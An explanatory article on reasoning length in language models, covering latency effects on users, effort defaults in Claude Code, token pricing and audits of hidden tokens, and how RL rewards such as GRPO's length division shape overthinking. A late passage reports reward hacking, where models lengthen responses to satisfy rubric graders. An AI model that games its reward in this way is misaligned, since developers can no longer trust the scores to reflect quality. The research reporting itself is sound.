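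How an answer appears on screen can have a much larger effect. To save money, compar:IA sometimes replayed a stored answer instead of generating a new one, and half of these replays finished within 0.3 seconds. Chen and colleagues compared votes on 265 texts that had appeared both ways. The same text won 57% of decisive votes when visitors watched it being written and 29% when it appeared almost at once. Voters also called the replayed text superficial and incorrect more often. A smaller experiment, *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), found that five seconds of displayed "thinking" changed how warm and competent a chatbot seemed, even though it generated its suggestions in the same way. If a model skips its thinking and answers instantly, users may underrate the answer for reasons unrelated to its quality.

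### Decisions that can be scored exactly

Impressions matter less when each decision has a known value. Barazandeh and colleagues built simulated decisions about samples of optical fibre and quantum dots. Claude Haiku 5.5 read a few noisy measurements and chose whether to accept the sample, reject it or keep working on it. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1, and rejecting earned 0, apart from tiny deductions for the work involved.

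The simulation is simple enough for a computer to calculate the best choice. Regret is the expected value the model gives up by choosing something else. If a sample has an 80% chance of being good, accepting it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points, so rejecting it has a regret of 0.6.

Across 1,200 decisions with no deadline, average regret was 0.268 points without thinking and 0.057 points with thinking at low effort. Thinking raised the price from about 31 cents to 55 cents per thousand decisions. It therefore reduced regret by about 0.21 points per decision for an extra $0.00024, which was worth the cost as long as a point was worth more than about a tenth of a cent.

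Medium and high effort brought no detectable further gain. The confidence intervals are consistent with a reduction in regret of at most 0.017 from low to medium effort and 0.007 from medium to high. High effort raised the price to 75 cents per thousand decisions and the 99th-percentile response time from 8.6 to 14.2 seconds.

The large gain from low effort may not carry over to other tasks. About 70% of it came from cases where Haiku, without thinking, asked to keep working on a sample it should have accepted. No time remained for more work, but Haiku had to infer this from the schedule. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also had less to gain. Its regret was 0.062 without thinking and 0.047 with it, a difference too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

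### Why the late answers were worth more

The researchers then added deadlines and left only two choices, accept or reject. If an answer came late, the system rejected the sample automatically. With a 60-second deadline, thinking scored 0.123 points more per decision than answering directly. With a 2.1-second deadline, the advantage was only 0.005, because 45% of the thinking answers were late.

One might try to predict such a result from two averages, the share of answers that arrive in time and the average gain per answer. Barazandeh and colleagues show why multiplying them can give the wrong number. Let π be the share of answers that are valid, meaning that the system can carry them out. For each valid answer, let *T* be 1 if it arrives in time and 0 if it doesn't, and let *g* be its gain over the automatic action. Then

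predicted gain = π × E[*T*] × E[*g*]

delivered gain = π × E[*T* × *g*]

The covariance of *T* and *g* is defined as E[*T* × *g*] − E[*T*] × E[*g*], so

overprediction = predicted gain − delivered gain = −π × Cov(*T*, *g*)

If answers that arrive in time tend to be worth less than late ones, the covariance is negative and the prediction is too high.

To put this in terms of measurable quantities, let *s* be the share of valid answers that arrive in time. The average gain is *s* × *g*on + (1 − *s*) × *g*late, where *g*on and *g*late are the average gains of on-time and late answers. Only the on-time answers deliver anything, so E[*T* × *g*] is *s* × *g*on. Substituting these gives

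overprediction = π × *s* × (1 − *s*) × (*g*late − *g*on)

In the researchers' example, every answer is valid and half arrive in time. The on-time answers gain 0.05 on average and the late ones 0.35, for an overall average of 0.2. Multiplying the on-time share by the overall average gain predicts 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The actual gain is only a quarter of that, 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, because late answers add nothing. The difference of 0.075 matches the formula, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.30.

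Haiku's answers showed a similar pattern. The researchers recorded answers to 1,200 new decisions, then checked which answers would have met a 2.1-second deadline.

| Thinking answers | Share | Average gain over rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 45% | 0.051 |
| Late | 55% | 0.251 |

Multiplying the averages gives a predicted gain of 0.073 per decision, but the actual gain from the on-time answers was only 0.023. Predicting the gain separately for groups of similar decisions lowered the estimate to 0.047, still about twice the actual gain.

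The reason is that the model could choose not to think, even in thinking mode. Of the on-time answers, 96% contained no thinking tokens. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens gained 0.53 on average, but none arrived within the 2.1-second deadline. The thinking may not have caused these larger gains, since the model may have thought longest about samples where a good decision was worth more.

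A repeat with 300 new decisions reproduced the overprediction but not the ranking of the two modes. Answering directly delivered more than thinking in the first run, while thinking was slightly ahead in the second, though that margin could be chance. The direction of the error depends on what happens after a missed deadline. When the researchers rescored the same answers as if the system accepted samples by default, multiplying the averages understated thinking's advantage at deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds.

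The best model can also change with the deadline. In a comparison that gave easy and hard decisions equal weight, Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking gained 0.454 per decision when every answer counted. When answers had to arrive within 2.1 seconds, it gained 0.047, while Sonnet 5.5 without thinking gained 0.284.

Other users' requests also affect whether an answer arrives in time. When the researchers raised the number of simultaneous requests to a server running Qwen3-8B from 8 to 56, the share of answers produced with thinking that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. The server's total output tripled, so an operator looking only at output could easily have mistaken the change for an improvement.

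The same arithmetic applies to a person who gives up after 30 seconds. If the model is slowest on the questions where its thinking helps most, its average accuracy will overstate what that person gets from it.

### The Claude Code default

Companies also have to choose a default amount of thinking. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows how hard it is to infer users' preferences from that default. When Claude Opus 4.6 came to Claude Code in February 2026, Anthropic set the default effort to high. Some users then complained that the model could think for so long that the program seemed frozen.

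According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company's own tests found that Claude Code was slightly less intelligent but much faster at medium effort on most tasks. Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March, and users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company made the effort setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April, Anthropic reversed the change, which it now calls the wrong trade-off, after users said they would rather start from higher intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

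The best-known complaint was an analysis apparently written by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), Laurenzo found that Claude had begun reading fewer files before changing code, making more mistakes and stopping too early more often. Laurenzo linked this to less thinking and called Claude "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

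Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News under the name bcherny that a separate change had hidden the thinking from the interface without reducing it, and that this had probably affected the analysis. The medium default came in March, so it can't explain the claimed drop in thinking of about 67% by late February. Cherny pointed to adaptive thinking, introduced on 9 February, as a possible explanation for that drop. With adaptive thinking, the model decides how long to think.

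Two other faults make the complaints even harder to interpret. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier thinking in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to write less lowered the quality of its code. A Microsoft research manager quoted by Nolan found Claude Code "extremely sloppy" even at maximum effort, so a lower default effort level can't have been the whole problem.

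Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, the company denied that the change was related to computing constraints or to Mythos, a larger model it was preparing. The public evidence can't settle the question. Lower effort saves computing power whatever the reason for choosing it, and Anthropic acknowledges that the change also made users' allowances last longer.

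### Why keeping a default says little

Users who stayed on medium didn't necessarily prefer it, since some didn't know about the change and others had no choice. Cherny says a dialog announced the change and let people opt out, but one user replying to bcherny noticed only when the quality of the work collapsed, and lost about a day fixing it. Nolan reports that subscribers to the Pro versions of Claude's desktop app and of Cowork, another Anthropic product, couldn't change the default at the time.

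Even well-informed users may not bother to change a setting that is slightly wrong for them. Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, model this choice. In their model, accuracy after *r* thinking tokens is

*Q*(*r*) = *D* + *A*(1 − e^(−*br*))

Here *D* is the accuracy without thinking, *A* is the most that thinking can add, and *b* sets how quickly the gains run out. If a right answer is worth *v* and each token costs the user *m* in money and waiting, the user's ideal amount of thinking is

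*r*\* = (1/*b*) × ln(*vAb*/*m*)

as long as *vAb* is greater than *m*. Otherwise the user is better off with no thinking. Keeping the default also brings a convenience benefit, δ, so the user accepts any default whose net value is within δ of the ideal, provided that the service is still worth using.

Suppose a right answer is worth 100 cents, thinking can add up to 30 points of accuracy, *b* is 1 per thousand tokens, and a thousand tokens cost the user 3 cents in money and waiting. The ideal amount of thinking is ln(10) thousand tokens, or about 2,300. If avoiding the settings menu is worth 2 cents to this user, they will keep any default between about 1,330 and 3,730 tokens. Within that range, the company couldn't tell from the user's behaviour whether its default was far too low or far too high.

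If δ is zero, the default makes no difference, because users always choose their own ideal level. In the cases Gundogan and colleagues computed, a provider that charges by the token set the default at the highest level users would accept. Their model assumes that users know exactly how thinking affects accuracy. Real users are less sure, which probably gives them even less reason to change a default.

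Complaints aren't a representative sample of preferences either, since people with demanding work have more reason to complain about low effort than people who mainly want quick fixes. A company could get better evidence by assigning default effort levels at random and comparing how much work people complete, how long it takes and how much they have to redo.

On 23 April 2026, Anthropic gave the Claude Code defaults as xhigh effort for Claude Opus 4.7 and high effort for all other models. It has since released newer models, whose defaults may differ. Claude Code sends its chosen effort level with each request to the API, the interface developers use to build their own products, so changing the default in Claude Code doesn't change it for other developers. Anthropic says that the three problems didn't affect the API, but its account doesn't give the API's default. A developer who wants consistent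 results should set the effort level explicitly and record it.

### What pricing rewards

The choice of default also affects the provider's profits. Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, show how charging for computation can lead a provider to use more than its customers would want. In their example, a user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents, and two providers charge 25% more than their costs. The first provider can offer either of these services:

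| Computation | Accuracy | Worth to the user | Price | User's gain | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | $1.40 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 |
| High | 90% | $1.80 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 |

The second provider's best offer would give the user a gain of about 38 cents, so the user chooses the first provider even if it uses high computation. The first provider can therefore switch to high computation and earn four times as much. The user loses 54 cents and the provider gains 19, so together they are worse off. A rival that offered the user a gain of 60 cents would prevent this, because the first provider would lose the customer by using high computation.

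In experiments with open models, the researchers found such markets to be up to 19% inefficient, measured by the combined gain to users and providers. They propose an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected quality for each kind of task. This would maximize the combined gain but guarantee users only the second-best value available to them.

Under a flat price, the provider has the opposite incentive, because each extra token costs it money and brings in no revenue. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) compares the two kinds of pricing using measurements from 106 programming tasks. Feng and Stiller varied the number of attempts per task rather than the length of thinking, but the provider faces a similar choice. For one Qwen model with thinking switched off, they calculated that suppliers sharing the revenue would make eight attempts under metered pricing and one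 under a flat price.

Which of these is the mistake depends on the user. In one run, eight attempts delivered 19 more right programs than a single attempt, but also eight more wrong ones. Feng and Stiller calculate that the extra attempts are worthwhile if the value of a right answer, in dollars, exceeds

0.10 + 0.42*d* + 2.97*h*

where *d* is the loss from a wrong answer and *h* is the cost of an hour's waiting. If a wrong program costs $1 and nobody is waiting, a right one has to be worth more than about 52 cents. If an hour's waiting also costs $1, the threshold rises to about $3.49. Waiting counts for so much partly because the system handled tasks in batches of 16. Below the threshold, metered pricing leads to too much computation. Above it, a fixed price leads to too little.

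The incentive under a fixed price depends on who pays for the computation. In Feng and Stiller's main case, a separate cloud company pays for it. If the model company chooses the number of attempts and pays the cloud company a fixed fee or a share of revenue, it earns the same however many it chooses.

Anthropic sells Claude both by subscription and by the token. Its subscriptions have usage limits, so lower effort can save the company money and give subscribers more requests. Axios reports that Anthropic had recently moved large enterprise customers to pricing based entirely on tokens, under which more thinking brings in more revenue. Cherny said during the dispute that the company would test high effort as the default for Teams and Enterprise users. Anthropic could have planned this because these customers needed better work or because it wanted to sell more tokens, and the pricing incentive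 alone doesn't establish its motive.

### Auditing thinking that users can't see

Per-token billing is especially hard to check when the provider hides the thinking. *CoIn* (2025) reports that hidden thinking tokens often outnumber answer tokens by at least ten to one. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls it "token inflation" when a provider adds hidden tokens that raise the bill without necessarily improving the answer. The provider could report tokens that the model never generated, or have the model generate useless ones.

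Researchers have proposed several audits. In *CoIn*, the provider commits to a record of the thinking without publishing it, and an outside auditor checks the number of tokens and whether samples of the text are relevant to the answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) uses the question and answer to estimate how long the thinking should have been, and compares the estimate with the bill. A third method, for cases where the customer can see the text, checks token counts for statistical irregularities.

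Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, tested all three audits and found that a dishonest provider could defeat each one. In the worst case, the provider could charge about $1,569 to a customer who owed $100 without the audit detecting it. The finding doesn't show that any provider does this. Much of the evidence in all three audits comes from the company being audited. Hoque and colleagues conclude that reliable checks need evidence outside the provider's control, such as secure hardware that certifies what it ran, cryptographic proofs of the computation, or a third party that repeats it.

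Customers can look for signs that a provider is lengthening its answers, but only in the visible output. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, found that a hidden instruction to write at length sharply lowers the probability of the token that ends the answer, but a second such instruction lowers it only a little more. In their audit, the customer therefore sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with a request that should lengthen the answer. If the request adds unusually little text, the provider may already be lengthening its answers.

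In tests on four open models, the audit detected inflation 85.1% of the time on average, with false alarms in fewer than 2% of cases. It flagged 7 of 15 commercial services, but those providers weren't necessarily cheating, because an undisclosed instruction to be thorough could have the same effect. The researchers count any such instruction as inflation, even if the provider meant it to improve the answers.

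Even an accurate token count would not show whether the thinking was worth its price. Customers can test this without seeing the thinking, by running a sample of their own tasks at two effort levels and comparing the results, waiting times and bills. Suppose that on 1,000 tasks, the higher level gives 40 more right answers, costs $20 more in total and adds 18 seconds to the average wait. Each additional right answer then costs 50 cents and takes seven and a half minutes of extra waiting, spread across all the tasks.

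## Tracing a stopping habit to the training reward

A user can work out how much money and waiting time an additional right answer takes, but the training that gave the model its stopping habits may not have accounted for either. When DeepSeek-AI trained R1 by reinforcement learning, a right answer earned the same reward after 500 tokens as after 15,000. That reward is the obvious possible cause of overthinking, but other parts of training can also affect when a model stops. The training formula can accidentally favour long wrong answers, a cap on length during training can teach a model to finish early, and the models that grade essays and advice tend to score longer ones higher.

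### What a reward for correct answers alone teaches

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward for stopping after *n* thousand tokens is *p*(*n*), the chance that the answer is right. This is the earlier net-value formula with *v* = 1 and the cost *c* = 0.

Suppose a model can use 2,000 tokens to recheck its answer, with a 1% chance of correcting a wrong answer and a 0.2% chance of making a right one wrong. The recheck raises the expected reward by 0.008, so training favours it. But a user who values a right answer at 100 cents and pays 2 cents per thousand tokens would pay 4 cents for a recheck worth 0.8 cents.

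The standard way to penalize delay in reinforcement learning is to multiply the reward by a discount factor γ for each step before it arrives. If γ were 0.9999 per token, a right answer after 10,000 tokens would receive only about 37% of its full reward. But developers of language models commonly set γ to 1, which removes the discount, according to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025). The paper advises against a lower value because it may make training less effective.

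Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that overthinking may come from rewards that give full credit for correct answers and neglect the computation used to produce the text. In their example, Qwen3-4B wrote 853 tokens when asked whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger, while GPT-4o wrote 13.

The lack of a length penalty can't be the whole explanation, because it removes a reason to stop but doesn't give the model a reason to continue. Once further checks leave the chance of a right answer unchanged, short and long answers receive the same average reward. Checks that spoil more right answers than they fix wrong ones lower the average reward, so this reward should discourage harmful overthinking, at least on problems like those in the training set.

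Easy questions may teach a model nothing about length. Under GRPO, if every sampled answer to a question is right, each earns the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, sampled eight answers to each problem in two common training sets. Only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other got both right and wrong answers. A model that always gets 2 + 3 right would learn nothing from that question, even if it wrote 900 tokens every time. It probably learned to recheck on harder problems, where rechecking sometimes earned a reward.

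### The length division in GRPO

GRPO adjusts the model to increase this quantity:

*J* = (1/*G*) × Σ over answers *i* of [ (1/*L*ᵢ) × Σ over tokens *t* of min( *ρ* × *A*ᵢ, clip(*ρ*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*ᵢ ) ]

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

*G* is the number of answers to the question, *L*ᵢ is the length of answer *i* in tokens, and *r*ᵢ is its reward. For each token, *ρ* is its probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps any single update small. *A*ᵢ is the advantage, which is positive for answers that beat the group's average and negative for the rest. Some versions also subtract a term that keeps the model close to its starting point.

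The part of the formula that matters for stopping is 1/*L*ᵢ, which divides each answer's advantage evenly among its tokens. Suppose two of eight answers are right, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Each token then gets a penalty of 0.00058 in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.000058 in one of 10,000. Training therefore pushes the model away from the short wrong answer's tokens more strongly. Among right answers, the division favors short ones, because each of their tokens gets more credit.

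Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that this division doesn't follow from the goal of maximizing reward. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the model to raise its expected reward, is then

gradient = E[ Σ over tokens *t* of ∇log *p*(token *t*) × (*R* − *B*) ]

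*R* is the answer's reward and *B* is a baseline, such as the group's average, that reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. Every token gets the full weight *R* − *B*, however long the answer is. The researchers' corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, a division that gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right.

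They found the same length division in five open-source implementations of PPO, the older method that GRPO simplifies, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They speculate that programmers carried it over from an earlier stage of training, where every block of text has the same length, so the division does no harm.

### Does the division make answers longer?

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with both formulas. Length rose along with reward in both runs. Under GRPO, length kept rising after the reward had begun to level off, while under Dr. GRPO it did not. On five sets of test problems, the model trained with Dr. GRPO wrote much shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy. This is good evidence that the division can produce surplus length but doesn't produce all of the growth.

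In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) measured the lengths of right and wrong answers separately. They trained a model of the same size on Countdown, a game in which players combine three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Under GRPO, right answers got slightly longer, while wrong answers first got shorter, then much longer. When the researchers used a simpler method, training the model only on its own right answers, lengths stayed fairly steady. Length rose again when they also trained the model to make wrong answers less likely.

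They blame spreading the penalty over tokens, but their experiment removed the wrong answers rather than the division. Their formula for the simpler method's update gives every token the same weight, regardless of the answer's length. If their software followed that formula, wrong answers grew longer even without length division. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned only from right answers, it solved 53.6% of Countdown problems, compared with 71.4% under GRPO, although a smaller model did better without wrong answers.

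Wrong answers can also get longer on average because the model gets different questions wrong. As training continues, the model solves the easier problems, so more of the remaining wrong answers come from hard problems that take longer. The average would then rise even if the model wrote as much as before on every question. Samineni and colleagues report fewer wrong answers as training continued, so this shift probably accounts for some of the rise they saw.

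Fatemi and colleagues propose a different mechanism, based on the token that ends the response. Training lowers the probability of the tokens in a wrong answer, including the final one, so the model becomes less likely to end at that point, while a right answer makes ending there more likely. This mechanism doesn't require dividing by response length. The end-of-thinking token is also part of the response, so the same argument should apply to it.

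The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Training penalizes the ending token of a wrong answer even without GRPO's division by answer length. The division makes that penalty larger the earlier the model stops, so the ending token of a 1,000-token wrong answer receives ten times the penalty of the ending token of a 10,000-token one.

To show that responses can grow longer without any gain in accuracy, Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems it never solved. Every answer earned a reward of −0.5, so the model couldn't have learned from success. Its responses still grew longer, and the training loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) fell as they did. But their analysis of this case again averages the loss over the length of the response, so the result isn't evidence against dividing by length as a cause.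 GRPO would behave differently on such problems, because a group of uniformly wrong answers produces no advantage.

An experiment by Mu and colleagues separates the two causes a little better. They trained models on only wrong or only right answers, then tested them with limits of 32,768 and 8,192 tokens. On the 2024 AIME problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on wrong answers scored 5.3 points lower under the tighter limit, and the one trained on right answers scored 3.8 points lower. Without the length division, the drops were 4.9 and 3.7 points. The model trained on wrong answers still seemed to need more tokens, which favours Fatemi and colleagues' account, although the differences are small and accuracy under a limit is only an indirect measure of length.

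The division can even shorten answers. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, consider its effect small in GRPO because right and wrong answers roughly balance. They found a larger effect in GSPO, a related method that clips whole answers rather than single tokens. In practice, GSPO discards more wrong answers than right ones, so the preference for short right answers dominates. Cancelling the division made answers longer and more accurate.

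| Model | Length with GSPO | Length without the division | AIME 2024 with GSPO | AIME 2024 without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

Removing GRPO's division doesn't guarantee short answers. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a formula that gives every token in a group equal weight. It still averaged over 12,000 tokens on the 2024 AIME problems and scored 19.5%. A version trained with a length penalty scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens. So something other than GRPO's division made the first model write far more than it needed.

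The size of the effect varies too. *R²PO* (2026) reports that on 100 GSM8K questions, wrong answers under GRPO averaged 295 tokens, up from 281 early in training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters gave answers whose median length fell during training. The division does create a bias, but we can't predict how long a model will think from that bias alone.

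### What a cap during training teaches

Training runs need a cap on length, because sampling very long answers is slow and expensive. A response that reaches the cap usually contains no final answer, so it earns nothing. The expected reward is therefore

expected reward = chance of finishing within the cap × accuracy of finished answers

Suppose the cap is 8,000 tokens. A thorough method would be right 90% of the time without the cap, but it finishes within it only half the time. A quicker method is right 70% of the time and finishes 95% of the time. If accuracy doesn't depend on whether an answer finishes, the thorough method gets an average reward of 0.45 and the quick one gets 0.665. Training will favour the quick method, and the model may keep that habit after its developers remove the cap.

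Mu and colleagues trained two DeepSeek models with a limit of 8,192 tokens, then compared their accuracy at that limit and at 32,768 tokens.

| Model and questions | Before training, 32,768 limit | Before training, 8,192 limit | After training, 32,768 limit | After training, 8,192 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 28.8% | 19.2% | 36.4% | 32.0% |
| 1.5B, AMC 2023 | 62.7% | 52.3% | 71.1% | 68.1% |
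| 7B, AIME 2024 | 55.3% | 39.3% | 54.4% | 51.7% |
| 7B, AMC 2023 | 82.7% | 69.8% | 84.9% | 84.3% |

The 7-billion-parameter model is the clearest case. Training left its AIME accuracy about the same under a generous token limit but raised it by 12 points under a limit of 8,192 tokens. Someone who tested the model only at the lower limit would conclude that it had become much better at mathematics, when it had mainly learned to finish sooner.

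All the models in this comparison had the same cap, so some of the shortening could come from other parts of the training. But the Budget Internalization study described earlier points to the same conclusion, because its model still wrote short answers when the researchers gave it a limit far above its training cap.

Developers can raise the cap as training goes on. Mu and colleagues raised it from 8,192 to 16,384 and then 24,576 tokens, and the smaller model's AIME score reached 40.5%. Part of that gain may come from the longer training.

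A cap doesn't necessarily stop wrong answers from growing. In one training run in *Residual Advantage* (2026), right answers stayed below about 4,000 tokens on average, while wrong ones mostly fluctuated between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the cap. The reward in that run penalized length only in right answers. Wrong answers may also grow for a more general reason. A cut-off response has no ending token, so training can't use it to teach the model where it should have stopped. If the formula also divides by length, the penalty per token is smallest in these responses. The model would then learn to finish in time mainly from right answers that did.

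### When a model does the grading

Essays and advice can't be checked against an answer key, so developers often score them with a reward model trained on human preferences. *λ-GRPO* (2025) summarizes earlier findings that reward models and their preference data often favour longer responses, and that much of the improvement in reward during this kind of training came from length rather than quality. Votes for the better of two answers also tend not to reflect the inconvenience of waiting, so a reward model trained on them is unlikely to penalize slow thinking.

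*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests for this preference with three answers to each grade-school mathematics problem: a concise right one, a wordy right one and a wrong one. The concise right answers and the wrong ones are similar in length, averaging 171 and 184 words. A sound reward model should score both right answers above the wrong one. If only one of the right answers scores above the wrong one, style is affecting how the model scores correctness.

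A reward that favours long answers can lengthen a model's answers without lengthening its thinking. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of mathematics, science and everyday requests, with a reward model scoring the everyday ones from −5 to 5. On those requests, the answers grew rapidly while the thinking stayed about the same length. The model could raise its score by writing longer answers, without thinking harder first.

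The researchers then added a penalty for answers much longer than the thinking before them. Thinking and answers then grew longer together, which they take as a sign of more deliberate reasoning. But their reward directly encourages longer thinking. If a 3,000-token answer follows 1,000 tokens of thinking, the 2,000-token gap lowers the reward by about 1.9 points under their formula. If the model adds 1,500 tokens of thinking, the gap falls to 500 and this penalty disappears, whether or not the extra thinking is useful. Their models scored well on writing and conversation tests, but those scores don't measure how much of the thinking was padding.

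When the model was trained on everyday requests alone, both its thinking and its answers became abnormally long after about 50 steps, even with the penalty, and the researchers stopped the run at around step 150. Including problems with checkable answers kept the growth in length gradual.

Some developers use rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer responses met more of the items that required something to be present, but not more of those that required something to be absent. The paper doesn't establish that the rubric caused the growth, though a checklist made mostly of things to include creates an obvious incentive to include more. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found similar growth on legal and financial questions,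 from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, with every grading model used in training.

Training with a reward model doesn't always make responses longer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that responses to open-ended requests were longer when the training requests were more open-ended, ranging from 400 tokens after training on mathematics to 729 after training on conversation. Before training, the average was 668, so only the conversation run clearly exceeded it. On MATH-500, responses stayed close to their original length in every run.

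### The case that long thinking earns its reward

DeepSeek-AI itself says the model thinks longer because this helps it solve problems. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* quotes DeepSeek-AI's researchers on R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained without worked examples. They attributed its growing thinking time to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications".

Several of the experiments above support this view. In the Dr. GRPO comparison, length and reward rose together at first even without the length division. Liu, Yin and colleagues got longer and more accurate answers when they removed a pressure towards short ones. They also found that answer length depended on the training problems. With the same formula, GSPO, an image-reading model's answers shrank when it trained on one set of questions and grew when the researchers added harder mathematics problems.

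Thinking can also disappear when it doesn't raise the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses to questions about sound recordings shrank almost to nothing under ordinary GRPO. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewarded models for giving a high probability to a reference answer. On tasks without checkable answers, where thinking brought no improvement, it fell to about 10 tokens and never recovered. On tasks with checkable answers, it dipped and then grew back. The researchers can't fully explain this, but it is what one would expect if models kept thinking only where it raised their reward.

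Nohara and colleagues trained models to reason at many different lengths and sampled several answers per problem. In many settings, the accuracy of individual answers peaked at a middling length and then levelled off or fell. The most common answer to each problem continued to be right more often as length increased, but individual answers varied more widely around it. A user who gets one answer therefore wouldn't see the benefit of the longer thinking, though someone who samples many answers and takes a vote might.

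Some of the habit also predates reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero. It already wrote "wait" and "let's check" in some of its answers. R1-Zero did this more often, though its answers with such passages weren't necessarily more accurate. Reinforcement learning evidently amplified a behaviour that the model had learned from ordinary text.

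Most plausibly, useful and surplus thinking grow together early in training, while accuracy is rising quickly, and the formula's biases continue to affect length after accuracy levels off. That would explain why length and accuracy appear closely linked in DeepSeek-AI's results but diverge in longer or more controlled runs. It also means that a chart of both rising together can't show which part of the length was necessary.

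### Tests that separate the explanations

Four experiments would help to distinguish thinking that earns its reward from thinking that training produced by accident.

| Experiment | Expected result if the length is useful | Expected result if it is an accident of training |
|---|---|---|
| Compare right and wrong answers to the same question, before and after training | Length grows mainly where accuracy improves | Wrong answers grow even where accuracy doesn't improve |
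| Retrain without the length division | Length stays about the same, or accuracy falls with it | Wrong answers get shorter and accuracy holds |
| Retrain with several caps, then test with one generous limit | Length is similar wherever the cap left enough room | Length follows the training cap |
| State a cost or a deadline in the question | The model drops checks that add little and keeps those that matter | Length doesn't change, or falls equally on all questions |

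The first comparison should use answers to the same question because raw averages are misleading. Fatemi and colleagues report that DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 3,518 tokens for right answers on MATH-500 and 11,519 for wrong ones, but most of that gap could come from the difficulty of the problems. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, removed the effect of difficulty by sampling 128 responses to each problem, and found that longer responses were still less likely to be right.

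Even this doesn't show that training taught the model to ramble. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model. When they read responses of different lengths to the same problem, the long ones had typically gone wrong early, for example by following a bad approach. They also cut wrong responses short and had the model continue from there. For most of these responses, continuing from the first 20% was markedly less likely to succeed than starting over. Long wrong answers may therefore just result from early mistakes. The evidence for an accident of training is instead growth in the length of wrong answers between two stages of training, on questions where the model's accuracy is unchanged.

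In the second experiment, the two copies should train on the same problems for the same number of steps, with both easy and hard training sets. The GSPO results show that the division can lengthen or shorten responses, so a single set of problems could give a misleading result. A third copy that learns only from right answers would help show whether wrong answers lengthen responses without the division.

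Looking at the whole distribution of response lengths helps when moving the cap, because a model that has learned to hurry will end many responses a little below the old cap even when it has much more room. Mu and colleagues tested models under two limits, but those models had trained under the same cap, so their comparison covers only half of this experiment.

The last test needs no access to training. An experimenter could ask the same questions twice, once with a note that the answer is for a pub quiz and every second counts, and once with a note that a mistake would cost $10,000. With the quiz note, a model that had learned to weigh time against the risk of a mistake should shorten its thinking most on questions where extra checks rarely change the answer. If it shortens its thinking by a third on every question, it is probably just following a request to be brief. A model trained only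 on correctness might still respond sensibly, because its training text includes a lot about deadlines. This test therefore shows whether a stopping habit is flexible, but not where it came from.

### What developers have disclosed

Outsiders could find the division only because DeepSeek-AI, unusually, published both R1's reward and the GRPO formula. Naver has described its use of length rewards in HyperCLOVA X THINK. Samineni and colleagues also list Kimi k1.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among the models trained with a length penalty in the reward.

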